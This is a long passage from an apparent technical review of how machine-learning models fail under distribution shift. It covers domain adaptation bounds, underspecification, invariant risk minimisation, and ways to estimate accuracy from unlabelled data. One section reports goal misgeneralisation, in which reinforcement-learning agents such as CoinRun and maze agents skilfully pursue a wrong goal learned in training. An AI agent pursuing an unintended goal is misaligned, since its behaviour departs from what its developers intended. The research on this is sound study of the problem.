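Let each classifier in $H$ predict "no" from some house number on and "yes" below it. Two such classifiers disagree on one stretch of the street, and any stretch contains almost equal shares of the odd and even houses, so the divergence is close to zero. Covariate shift also holds on both streets, because no house changes its answer. A learner receives the same data on both streets, but every prediction that is right on the first is wrong on the second. Its error rates on the two streets therefore add up to 100%, so it is wrong at least half the time on one of them.

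The two streets differ in $\lambda$, which is zero on the first and close to 1 on the second. A richer set of classifiers would not help. If $H$ included a classifier that separates odd from even numbers, $\lambda$ would be zero on both streets, but the divergence would reach its maximum and the limit would rise to at least 100%. Deep networks can have the same problem because they can usually fit both distributions at once, which keeps $\lambda$ small, but can also tell them apart, which makes the divergence large.

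Importance weighting, which corrects for known changes in the frequency of inputs, has the same weakness. Suppose training inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 100, with label 1 everywhere except between 70 and 90, where the label is 0. A classifier predicts 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it. The best cut-off is 70, which is wrong only on inputs above 90. If all deployment inputs lie above 90, this classifier predicts 0 for all of them, while a classifier weighted towards the training examples above 90 predicts 1. Weighting therefore raises accuracy from 0 to 100% if the labels there are still 1, but lowers it from 100% to 0 if they have changed to 0, and unlabelled inputs cannot be used to tell which is the case.

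Stronger assumptions help, but learning may still require a very large number of examples. Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even with very strong assumptions about how the two distributions are related, the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. In some settings, though, most of these examples can be unlabelled ones from deployment, which are often much cheaper to collect.

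Theorems about size generalisation also make a strong assumption, that the correct rule is the same at every size. Even under this assumption, some networks fit every small graph perfectly but fail on larger ones, and for some transformers no algorithm can compute how long the training strings must be for the model to generalise to longer ones.

### Identical training, different models

Supporters of the fourth view can cite research as well as hypothetical examples. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out training data. These models may have learned different rules, in which case they will behave differently on new data.

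They contrast underspecification with failures that the training data make unavoidable. For example, doctors sometimes draw on the skin around lesions they judge to be cancerous. Because the ink reflects the doctor's judgement, a model has to use it to make the best possible predictions on photographs of marked lesions, and that model will do worse on photographs without ink. In an underspecified problem, a model with the right rule would score as well as any other on data like the training data, but the training procedure does not favour it.

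To test for underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other random elements of training. They also took BiT, a larger model pretrained on a much bigger collection of images, and made 30 versions by varying only the random elements of its final training on ImageNet. They tested all the models on strongly altered ImageNet photographs and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. The spread in the table is the standard deviation between copies, in percentage points.

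| Test images | ResNet-50, average accuracy | Spread | BiT, average accuracy | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 | 86.2% | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 | 51.5% | 0.8 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 | 72.3% | 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 | 52.0% | 0.5 |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied about 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. If their accuracies followed a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 copies would be about 11 percentage points apart. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images was almost no help in predicting its accuracy on altered ones. Pretraining on more data reduced the spread on pixelated images but not on images with altered contrast, where BiT varied more than ResNet-50.

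This limits how precisely the straight lines that relate ID to OOD accuracy can forecast OOD accuracy, but it doesn't contradict them, because they compare models whose ID accuracies differ widely. The random seed alone would typically cause an error of a couple of points for pixelated images, but only a fraction of a point for ObjectNet, the only shifted test set in the table that uses unaltered photographs.

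However, models with similar average scores can make different mistakes. Pairs of ResNet-50 copies gave different answers for 51% of ObjectNet images, compared with about 25% of ImageNet images from the same classes. Matching scores therefore don't make two copies interchangeable for a user who cares about particular objects.

The problem also occurred in a model that detects eye disease caused by diabetes. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies on photographs from four types of camera and tested them on a fifth. The copies' performance varied more on the new camera than on the ordinary test set. Two copies gave probabilities that were equally reliable on all four familiar cameras but clearly differed in reliability on the new one. A hospital with that camera could not have used the ordinary test results to choose between them.

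### Agents that pursue the wrong goal

In reinforcement learning, a network called an agent chooses actions, and training reinforces those that lead to reward. In deployment, an agent can fail by acting clumsily or by skilfully pursuing the wrong goal, which is called goal misgeneralisation. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

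Langosco and colleagues' best-known example uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of each level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they placed it at random, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward was correct, but "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward on every training level, so this is another case of underspecification.

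The part of the network that chooses moves and the part that estimates future reward had learned different wrong rules. The reward estimates were highest next to the wall at the end of the level, with or without a coin. But when Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall, it kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall.

Small changes to the training levels can rule out the wrong goal. Placing the coin at random in 2% of them greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of a level then found coins anywhere in the level.

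Even if 2% of training examples distinguish the intended goal from a wrong one, a model may still learn the wrong one. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why, using the example of a mouse trained to find cheese in a maze. If the cheese is in the top-left corner in 99% of training mazes, a mouse that always goes to that corner misses at most 1% of the available reward. Training rarely finds the perfect policy, and if it stops within 1% of the best possible reward, it may stop at this one. If the cheese is elsewhere in deployment, the same mouse could miss nearly all the reward. In the paper's experiments with standard training, agents learned the wrong goal in this maze and in a more complex game until about 10% of training levels distinguished the two goals. In a third game, about 1% was enough.

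Their remedy is to choose training levels by regret, the gap between the agent's reward on a level and the best possible reward there. An adversary looks for high-regret levels for the agent to train on. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is away from the corner, so such mazes become common in training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest achievable is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward in deployment, whatever the mixture of levels there.

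This guarantee assumes that the adversary can generate every kind of level found in deployment and that the reward is correct on all of them. Practical methods only approximate the ideal adversary. All of them trained agents to find the cheese when 1% of mazes distinguished the goals, but most failed when such mazes were rare enough. In the more complex game, one version did worse than standard training because its estimates of regret were poor.

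An agent's goal in unfamiliar settings may still be partly predictable. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 agents to reach an object of a given shape and colour in a maze, some of which they then trained on a second object. Afterwards they placed each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which one it reached first. Most agents had consistent preferences. Object scores fitted on three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 90% of the remaining pairs.

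Shape usually influenced these choices more than colour, and preferences from the first stage of training often lasted through the second. Brown and Young built a simple model of how preferences develop during training, with 57 values shared by all the agents. When they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it also predicted the preferences of agents with two. So the training objective and the network's learning tendencies together may nearly determine what an agent will do in new mazes, though the objective alone does not.

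But researchers have to measure those tendencies, which may not carry over to other networks or tasks. Brown and Young used one type of network and one simple kind of maze. In an earlier maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained to reach yellow lines chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape.

### Learning what stays constant

Some researchers have tried to get the missing assumption from the data. If the training examples come from several environments, such as different hospitals, a relation that holds in all of them may also hold in the next one. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) presents a training method based on this idea.

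The method splits a network into a representation $\Phi$, which extracts features from the input, and a final classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) gives the condition that they have to satisfy:

$$w \in \arg\min_{\bar w}\, R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{for every training environment } e$$

Here $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$. The same final classifier must be the best possible for these features in every environment. The method minimizes training loss among the networks that meet this condition.

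Suppose the colour of a tissue stain matches the diagnosis in 95% of slides from one hospital and 85% from another, while the shape of the cells matches it in 80% of slides from both. A model trained in the ordinary way relies heavily on the stain. But a model that reports probabilities should be 95% confident in the stain at the first hospital and 85% at the second, so no single final classifier is best for both. If the model uses only cell shape, it should be 80% confident at either hospital, and the same classifier is best for both. If a third hospital used a different stain, the model based on shape would still be right about 80% of the time.

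The method fails if the environments are too alike. If the stain had matched 90% of diagnoses at both hospitals, the stain would have passed the test too. The method can also fail when the environments differ, because several unreliable features can combine into one that looks reliable. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) analyses failures of the method. For a simple example of such a combination, suppose two features, say stain colour and image brightness, each equal the diagnosis (+1 or −1) times some strength, plus noise that is the same in every environment.

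| Hospital | Strength of stain | Strength of brightness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, in training | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Second, in training | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Deployment | −2 | −2 | −4 |

Neither feature is constant across the two training hospitals, but their sum is. The method keeps the sum because it lowers the training loss and passes the test, but in deployment the sum predicts the wrong diagnosis. A third training hospital with strengths of 2 and 1 would expose the problem, since the sum there is 3. In general, $k$ such unreliable features have some combination that looks constant unless there are more than $k$ sufficiently different environments. An image may contain thousands of these features, and developers rarely have data from that many hospitals.

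*Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) explains that the main guarantee for invariant risk minimisation covers only linear representations and classifiers, and only when the environments meet certain diversity conditions. The guarantee therefore does not cover deep networks on images. The exact optimisation problem is also generally infeasible, so researchers have to use approximations.

Another approach is to train the representation so that its features have the same distribution in training and deployment, which makes the divergence between them small. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet Des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a counterexample in which such features and a low training error do not lead to successful transfer. This could happen if half the images in each distribution show cats and half show dogs, and a network gives training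 cats the same features as deployment dogs, and training dogs the same features as deployment cats. The divergence and the training error are then both zero, but $\lambda$ has risen to 1 and every deployment prediction is wrong.

Experiments have also been disappointing. Researchers usually train a model on all environments but one and measure its accuracy on the one left out, for example training on photographs and paintings and testing on sketches. Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, who had helped propose invariant risk minimisation, compared many methods this way in a benchmark called DomainBed and found ordinary training hard to beat. Yu and colleagues, reviewing the field in 2025, still knew of no method that had significantly improved on it. They add that methods based on invariance have mostly been limited to tabular data, and that training for the worst distribution within some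 distance of the training data tends to be too pessimistic.

Tuning may be part of the difficulty. These methods usually have a setting for how strongly to enforce the extra condition. A model scores better on held-out data from the training environments if it uses a spurious correlation that holds there, so choosing the setting by that score leads to weak enforcement. Choosing it well would require data from deployment.

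### The reply that real shifts have structure

Critics of the fourth view can argue that its theorems allow for shifts that almost never happen, such as cellars alternating with house numbers, and that its limits are loose for this reason. In the worked example, the 37% limit allows for the largest change in disagreement between any two classifiers. If the disagreement between $h$ and $h^*$ rose only from 6% to 8%, the deployment error would be at most 9%. Words such as "plot" and "lid" raise the divergence because they make book reviews easy to tell from kitchenware reviews, but they have little to do with whether the customer was pleased.

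The regular link between ID and OOD accuracy in image classification also suggests that many real shifts are far from the worst case. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, describe this link as widely observed. In their theoretical work, they assume that a shift changes only features irrelevant to the label, which they consider a natural assumption. Even then the link can reverse, as it did in their experiments when models memorised wrong labels in data that also contained a spurious correlation.

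Defenders of the fourth view don't claim that models usually fail, so they can accept that most shifts have structure. They argue that this structure is itself an assumption, which someone has to justify for the case at hand. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues therefore ask for assumptions that an expert in the field can judge, and think that few of those in use qualify. Network engineers can judge whether a full queue takes less time to clear on a faster link. A radiologist would find it much harder to judge whether any of the many classifiers a neural network can represent would have a low error on both the old scanner and the new one, and harder still to know whether training has found such a classifier.

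## When the link between familiar and new accuracy breaks, and whether unlabelled data reveal it

A radiologist who can't judge an assumption about a new scanner in advance may still be able to check it once the new scans arrive, even before anyone has labelled them. The first view holds that accuracy on familiar data is a good enough guide to accuracy on new data, at least for choosing between models. The fourth view holds that this link can break and that a user without labels may not notice. Researchers have found conditions under which the link reverses, and they have built many methods for estimating accuracy from unlabelled inputs.

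### How the trend reverses

For extreme molecular properties, a good score on in-distribution data did not guarantee a good score on out-of-distribution data. A reversed link between the two scores is worse than a weak one, because it makes the model with the best in-distribution score the worst choice for deployment.

Spurious correlations can reverse the link between familiar and new accuracy. Suppose a tissue stain matches the diagnosis in 90% of training slides and 10% of deployment slides, while cell shape matches it in 80% of both. A model that uses only the stain scores 90% and then 10%, while one that uses only shape scores 80% on both. Accuracy on new data therefore tends to fall as accuracy on familiar data rises if models differ mainly in how much they rely on the stain, but the two rise together if models differ mainly in general skill. A real collection of models may differ in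 both ways. Sanyal and colleagues credit Teney and colleagues, among others, with earlier experiments in which the positive link held on most datasets but not all. Teney's group also gave a simple linear example in which extra spurious features affect ID and OOD error differently.

Sanyal and colleagues consider another factor, wrong training labels that the model fits exactly. Suppose a few photographs of cats are labelled "dog". The cat's features point to the right label, so a network that reproduces the wrong one has to use something else in the photograph, such as the pattern of the carpet. Each memorised mistake adds weight to features that are irrelevant to the task. These weights may do little harm on familiar data, but their effects can add up if a shift changes many of these features at once.

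Their theorem concerns a linear classifier, which predicts +1 if its weighted total is positive. The shift changes only irrelevant features. Three conditions are enough for failure: the classifier gives at least some minimum weight to many irrelevant features, the shift on average moves them in the direction that lowers the total, and the totals on familiar inputs are too small to absorb the change. An input that the classifier had correctly labelled +1 then becomes wrong with probability at least

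$$1 - \exp\left(-\frac{k\,(\tau\gamma - C/k)^2}{2\sigma^2 M^2}\right)$$

Here $k$ is the number of irrelevant features with a non-zero weight, $\tau$ and $M$ are the smallest and largest sizes of those weights, and $C$ is the largest total on a familiar input. The shift lowers the total by at least $\gamma$ per unit of weight on average, and $\sigma$ limits how much each feature's shift varies. The table uses weights of 0.1, $\gamma = 0.5$, $\sigma = 1$ and $C = 1$.

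| Irrelevant features in use | Average fall in the total | Guaranteed chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | None |
| 40 | 2 | 71% |
| 100 | 5 | 99.97% |

A shift in one direction harms only one of the two classes, but deployment data that mix shifts in opposite directions can harm both.

More training data can make this worse. If 1% of labels are wrong, a model has ten times as many mistakes to memorise in a million examples as in 100,000. In a simulation with wrong labels, larger training sets raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy. This is also a problem for the third view, because developers often collect labels for very large datasets automatically.

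Sanyal and colleagues then looked for the reversal in neural networks. In Colored MNIST, the task is to tell whether a handwritten digit is below 5, and the digit's colour is correlated with the answer. They flipped some of the training labels, trained small networks to zero training error, and tested them on correctly labelled digits whose colour was less correlated with the answer. Models with higher ID accuracy also had higher OOD accuracy when few training labels were wrong, but lower OOD accuracy when many were.

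They repeated the test with more than 400 networks that classify satellite images. In the training set, the labels correlated with the region of the world, and they added label noise with a probability of 0.5.

| Training labels | Fitted exactly? | Models with higher ID accuracy had |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy | Yes | Lower OOD accuracy |
| Clean | Yes | Higher OOD accuracy |
| Noisy | No | Higher OOD accuracy, but with a weaker link |

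This much noise is far more than most developers would accept, and the reversal in these datasets also needed the spurious correlation. The experiments therefore show how the trend can reverse, but don't establish that it often does. Stopping training early or using a smaller network kept the link positive even with noisy labels, so both may be useful precautions.

### Estimates from confidence

A user with unlabelled deployment data can estimate accuracy from them instead of assuming that the trend holds. A classifier gives each class a probability, and its confidence is the highest of these. The simplest estimate of accuracy is the average confidence on the new inputs, but neural networks tend to be overconfident. Two common corrections use labelled validation data, meaning held-out data from the training distribution.

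Suppose a model is right on 90% of validation examples with an average confidence of 95%, and its average confidence on deployment inputs is 83%. The difference-of-confidences method subtracts the 12-point drop in confidence from the validation accuracy, which gives an estimated accuracy of 78%. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) instead sets a confidence threshold that 90% of validation examples exceed, to match the validation accuracy. If 70% of deployment examples exceed the same threshold, the estimated accuracy is 70%.

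| Method | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 83% | 83% |
| Difference of confidences | 90% − (95% − 83%) | 78% |
| ATC | 100% − 30% | 70% |

The three methods' results differ by up to 13 points on the same outputs, and the user can't determine from the unlabelled data which is right. ATC requires the number of answers below the threshold to keep matching the number of errors. Some answers below the threshold can be correct, as long as the same number above it are wrong.

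### Estimates from agreement

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to recover the linear trend without labels. They measured how often pairs of neural networks gave the same answer, on familiar inputs and on new ones. When OOD accuracy follows a line on the probit scale, OOD agreement follows almost the same line.

For example, suppose one pair of networks agrees on 84% of familiar inputs and 69% of new ones, which are probits of 1.0 and 0.5, and another pair agrees on 98% and 90%, or 2.0 and 1.3. The line through these points has a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of −0.3. A network with an ID accuracy of 93.3% has a probit of 1.5, so its predicted OOD probit is $0.8 \times 1.5 - 0.3 = 0.9$, which is an accuracy of about 82%. In practice, one would fit the line to many pairs.

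The next table gives some of the measured lines for accuracy and agreement.

| Shift | Slope, accuracy | Slope, agreement | $R^2$, accuracy | $R^2$, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet replication | 0.946 | 0.972 | 0.997 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10 replication (CIFAR-10.2) | 0.768 | 0.839 | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 0.834 | 0.870 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from later years | 0.952 | 0.954 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
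| Wildlife photographs from new cameras | 0.700 | 0.411 | 0.738 | 0.424 |
| Tumour slides from a new hospital | 0.373 | 0.381 | 0.263 | 0.226 |

Where the line held, the estimates were within 2 percentage points of the true accuracy on average. On the wildlife photographs and tumour slides, neither accuracy nor agreement between models followed a line closely. Users can therefore plot their own models' agreement, and if the points scatter, that is a sign that a forecast from ID accuracy is unreliable.

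It is unclear why the method works. Two networks could agree on the same wrong answers, and Baek and colleagues stress that there was no prior reason to expect the lines to match. The lines match only for neural networks. Random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers follow the accuracy line on foggy images, but agreement among them follows a different line. The method also needs several models, which a user who has bought only one doesn't have. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) adapts the method to foundation models, which are large models pretrained on broad data and reused for many tasks.

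### Estimates from class proportions

Another family of methods also uses the proportions of the classes. If half the training images show cats and a model calls three quarters of the new images cats, some of those answers are probably wrong. One such method, confidence optimal transport, assigns each new prediction to a class so that the classes have the same proportions as in the training data, choosing the assignment that changes the predicted probabilities least. The average change is the estimated error.

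Take four images, of which two should be cats and two dogs.

| Predicted chance of a cat | Assigned class | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Cat | 0 |
| 90% | Cat | 0.1 |
| 60% | Dog | 0.6 |
| 0% | Dog | 0 |

The estimated error is $0.7/4 = 17.5\%$. Average confidence would give 12.5%, because it counts the third image as a fairly likely cat. A variant sets a threshold on the changes, much as ATC does on confidence. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) applies optimal transport to radar, with the training labels as the reference. Most of its error-rate estimates were within 0.1 of the true rate.

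These methods fail if the class proportions have changed. If all four images showed cats and the model correctly classified them all with full confidence, the estimated error would be 50%.

### A bound from a critic

An estimate that is right on average can still be badly wrong for a particular hospital. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, therefore aim for an upper limit on the error. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the model on training inputs and disagree with it as often as possible on deployment inputs. The disagreement discrepancy is the difference between the two disagreement rates:

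$$\Delta(h,h') = \varepsilon_{\text{deploy}}(h,h') - \varepsilon_{\text{train}}(h,h')$$

where $h$ is the model, $h'$ is the critic, and $\varepsilon(h,h')$ is how often they give different answers. If $y^*$ is the true labelling, the model's deployment error is exactly its training-distribution error plus $\Delta(h,y^*)$. Nobody can calculate $\Delta(h,y^*)$ without labels. The method assumes that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large, $\Delta(h,y^*) \le \Delta(h,h')$, in which case

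$$\varepsilon_{\text{deploy}}(h) \le \varepsilon_{\text{train}}(h) + \Delta(h,h') + \sqrt{\frac{(n_S + 4n_T)\log(1/\delta)}{2\,n_S\,n_T}}$$

with probability $1-\delta$, where the errors and $\Delta$ are now measured on $n_S$ validation and $n_T$ deployment examples. Suppose the model is wrong on 5% of validation examples, and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of these and on 28% of deployment examples. With 10,000 examples of each kind and $\delta = 0.01$, the limit is $5 + 25 + 3.4 = 33.4\%$.

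The bound of Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues allows for the worst pair of classifiers that a training method could produce. Rosenfeld and Garg's bound concerns only the model in use, and its critic is a simple linear classifier on top of that model's features or output scores. They argue that the true labels are not chosen to maximise the discrepancy with the model, so a critic trained to maximise it should usually find a larger discrepancy than the true labels produce.

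They tested the bound on 11 collections of images. The results below leave out models trained to make training and deployment inputs look alike.

| Method | Cases where the true error was no higher than predicted | Average size of the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10% | 10.9 points |
| Optimal transport | 26% | 7.0 points |
| ATC | 29% | 6.7 points |
| Bound, critic on output scores | 99% | 14.9 points |
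| Bound, critic on all features | 100% | 28.1 points |

ATC and optimal transport overestimated accuracy in about three cases out of four, whereas an unbiased estimate would do so in about half. The gap between estimated and true accuracy grew as true accuracy fell. The bound is meant to avoid overestimates, which makes it less precise.

For models trained to make familiar and new inputs look alike, the bound on output scores held in only 75% of cases. Such training removes the differences a critic needs to agree with the model on one distribution and disagree on the other. Those differences could also be lost by accident. If a network represents blond men and dark-haired men in the same way, no critic built on its features can tell them apart. The 11 collections did not include the face and bird datasets on which other estimators do worst.

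### ODP-Bench

Earlier tests of these methods relied heavily on artificially damaged images, and some compared only models of the same design. Yu and colleagues built *ODP-Bench* (October 2025) to test the methods more broadly. It applies ten methods to 1,444 trained models of different designs and 29 datasets. It scores each method by the rank correlation between estimated and true accuracy, which is 1 if the method ranks the models correctly and −1 if it exactly reverses their order. Yu and colleagues call a method effective on a dataset if the correlation is above 0.7.

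| Dataset | ATC | Agreement | Transport with threshold | Nuclear norm | Effective methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C (artificial damage) | 0.951 | 0.991 | 0.990 | 0.934 | 9 |
| NICO++ (new backgrounds) | 0.970 | 0.932 | 0.965 | 0.797 | 9 |
| ImageNet replication | 0.993 | 0.996 | 0.986 | 0.260 | 5 |
| DomainNet (six styles of picture) | 0.841 | 0.433 | 0.874 | 0.563 | 2 |
| iWildCam (wildlife, new cameras) | 0.669 | 0.508 | 0.618 | 0.103 | 0 |
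| TerraInc (wildlife, new cameras) | 0.370 | 0.422 | −0.062 | 0.440 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 (slides, new hospital) | 0.296 | −0.637 | 0.668 | 0.632 | 2 |
| Waterbirds (waterbirds on land) | 0.219 | 0.473 | −0.883 | 0.449 | 1 |
| CelebA (blond men) | 0.392 | 0.162 | −0.825 | 0.498 | 0 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays of ill women) | 0.052 | −0.530 | −0.853 | 0.327 | 1 |

Agreement was effective on 20 of the 29 datasets, ATC on 19 and transport with a threshold on 18. A method that slightly alters each image and checks whether the answer changes was effective on 15 of the 27 image datasets. Each of the other six methods was effective on at most seven datasets.

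The nuclear norm, one of those six, is the sum of the singular values of the table of predicted probabilities. It is high when a model is confident and spreads its answers over many classes. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) found it the most reliable of 12 measures, but *ODP-Bench* found it effective on only seven datasets. Results evidently depend heavily on the choice of datasets and models, so a method's success in one comparison is weak evidence that it will work on a new shift.

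The size of the shift doesn't explain the failures. The image-altering method's estimates got worse as artificial damage became more severe, yet nine methods worked on NICO++, where the shift is also strong. Yu and colleagues suggest that NICO++ mostly changes the inputs and changes the link between input and answer much less.

On the hospital slides, picking the model with the best agreement-based estimate would probably have meant picking a below-average one. The correlation for ordinary optimal transport was 0.796 on the same slides but −0.922 on CelebA. A user without labels would have had no obvious way to tell which result applied to their own data. The scatter in the agreement plot could have signalled a problem with the slides, as it did in the tests by Baek and colleagues, but it could not have shown users which model to choose.

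### Why confident shortcuts defeat the estimators

In the CelebA task, a model decides whether a person in a photograph has blond hair. Most of the blond people in the training data are women, so models learn to use sex as a shortcut. *ODP-Bench* tests them only on blond men, and they tend to answer "not blond" with high confidence.

ATC then fails because these wrong answers lie above its threshold. In the earlier example, ATC estimated 70% accuracy because 30% of deployment answers fell below the threshold. If the model had used a shortcut and stayed confident on those inputs, the estimate would have been 90% or more. A model that relies more on the shortcut can be more confident and less accurate, so ATC may rank it above a more accurate model.

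Agreement has a similar weakness. Two networks that have learned the same shortcut agree on blond men because both misclassify them. Their points might even lie close to a line, and then the usual warning sign, scatter around the line, would be missing.

Optimal transport fails on CelebA for a different reason. Everyone in the test set is blond, so a perfect model would give the same answer every time. The method would assign that model a high error because its answers are very far from the class proportions in training. A model that wrongly calls most of the men "not blond" would get a lower error estimate because its answers are closer to those proportions. Yu and colleagues note that these methods assume only a small change in class proportions, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to them, but a user without labels can't easily check that assumption.

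To test whether spurious correlations were the cause, Yu and colleagues applied five methods to each class of PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Each test set again contained a single class, but without a strong spurious correlation. The average rank correlation was between 0.64 and 0.79, compared with 0.28 for the same five methods on CelebA. This supports their explanation, though PACS and CelebA differ in other ways.

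### Estimators from 2026

Newer methods try to fix particular weaknesses. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) presents MOVAL, a tool that addresses the problem of rare classes. Models trained mostly on common classes tend to be overconfident when they predict those classes and underconfident when they predict rare ones. A single threshold averages over these two errors, so MOVAL sets a separate threshold or correction for each predicted class, then combines several confidence measures. It can also estimate other quantities, such as the share of diseased cases that a model finds.

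MOVAL's developers tested it in 6,572 settings across six tasks. Its estimates of classification accuracy were off by an average of 3.1 percentage points, compared with 4.9 for the best existing method. Most of the classification shifts were artificial, but MOVAL also did well on skin lesions photographed at seven other institutions, with an average error of 3.9 points, compared with 20.8 for raw confidence.

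Large changes in class proportions remain difficult. When a test set contained only the two rarest classes, separate corrections helped more than usual, reducing the average error from 27.0 to 21.7 points, but an estimate with that much error is still of little use. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues recommend the tool for changes of scanner, protocol or site that leave the link between input and answer mostly intact. They say no guarantee is possible for arbitrary shifts, and they advise labelling a small sample when the shift may be severe. A large disagreement between confidence measures is one sign of a severe shift.

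A model's confidence can't reveal the mistakes it makes with high confidence, so another approach adds a second model that was trained differently. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents FRAP, which uses CLIP, a model trained on captioned web images. FRAP rescales CLIP's probabilities to resemble those of the tested model, then averages the two sets, giving more weight to whichever model is more confident about the image. It then scores how well the tested model's answer matches the average. A threshold on this score, set on validation data as in ATC, gives the estimated error.

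| Method | Average error over 18 test sets | CIFAR-10, natural shifts | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRAP with CLIP | 6.5 points | 2.1 | 12.4 |
| Transport with threshold | 6.7 points | 12.0 | 13.8 |
| ATC | 8.5 points | 12.0 | 10.3 |
| Difference of confidences | 12.7 points | 11.5 | 2.0 |

FRAP was far better than the other three on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, but it was less accurate than transport with a threshold on ImageNet photographs. It was poor on handwritten digits, which CLIP reads badly. Overall it was only slightly better than optimal transport, and it came first on 6 of the 18 test sets. Replacing CLIP's answers with random ones raised the average error only to 8.1 points, so CLIP contributed less than one might expect. The developers did not test FRAP on CelebA or similar data. It could help there if CLIP does not use the same shortcut, but blond men may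 also be uncommon in the web images CLIP learned from.

These averages are less impressive when compared with estimates from a few labels. If the true accuracy is 70%, an estimate from about 30 randomly chosen labelled examples is off by 6.7 points on average, which is about as good as FRAP and requires no assumption about the shift. Unlabelled methods are most useful where even 30 labels are hard to get, or where a user has to check hundreds of models or sites.

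*Learning to Evaluate* (Pham, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) presents MetaEvaluator, a method for users who have to check many models. It is trained on a pool of models whose accuracy under various shifts is already known, and learns how changes in their outputs relate to changes in accuracy. It then uses this relationship to estimate a new model's accuracy on unlabelled data. To get enough shifts for image classifiers, the researchers edited photographs automatically, changing the lighting, materials, camera, background or context. The method assumes that new models and shifts resemble those in the pool, instead of making an assumption about one model's confidence.

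*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that most research on such estimates relies on strong assumptions about the source of a change, typically that only the inputs have changed. After deployment, the population and the quality of the data may change together. For example, a clinic might start to see older patients in the same month that a sensor starts failing.

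### What would settle the dispute

Unlabelled data are sometimes insufficient because the same inputs can have different correct answers, and no experiment can refute this. It is still unknown how often, in ordinary use, the link between ID and OOD accuracy breaks without any sign in the unlabelled data. *ODP-Bench* can't show this, since many of its datasets became standard tests because models do badly on them.

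A better study would choose its deployments before anyone knew the results, for example the next 100 hospitals to install a certain kind of model. For each one, researchers would record an estimate of accuracy and a warning signal, such as the scatter in the agreement plot, before labelling a few hundred random cases. They would then count silent failures, where the estimate was off by more than, say, 10 points and there was no warning signal. If there were none in 100 independent deployments, the true rate would probably be below 3%, and the first view would be a sound working rule for that kind of deployment. If there were ten or more, hospitals would need to label their own cases.

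A smaller experiment could test whether unlabelled data reveal a reversed trend. In a large group of Sanyal and colleagues' satellite models, higher ID accuracy goes with lower OOD accuracy. Researchers could measure how often pairs of these models agree on the new images. If OOD agreement fell as ID agreement rose, a user could detect the reversal without labels. If OOD agreement rose instead, a user would see no sign of the reversal and could choose the model with the highest ID accuracy, which would be the worst one to deploy.

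## Whether theory and scale account for failures on longer and harder problems

The second and third views lead to different forecasts when deployment problems need more steps than those in training, a difference in difficulty that does not arise between earlier and later satellite images. On the second view, which predicts failure from the rule a model has learned, theory should identify the tasks on which a transformer will fail. On the third, failures should become rarer on every task as models grow and train on more varied problems.

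### Seven theories tested on nineteen tasks

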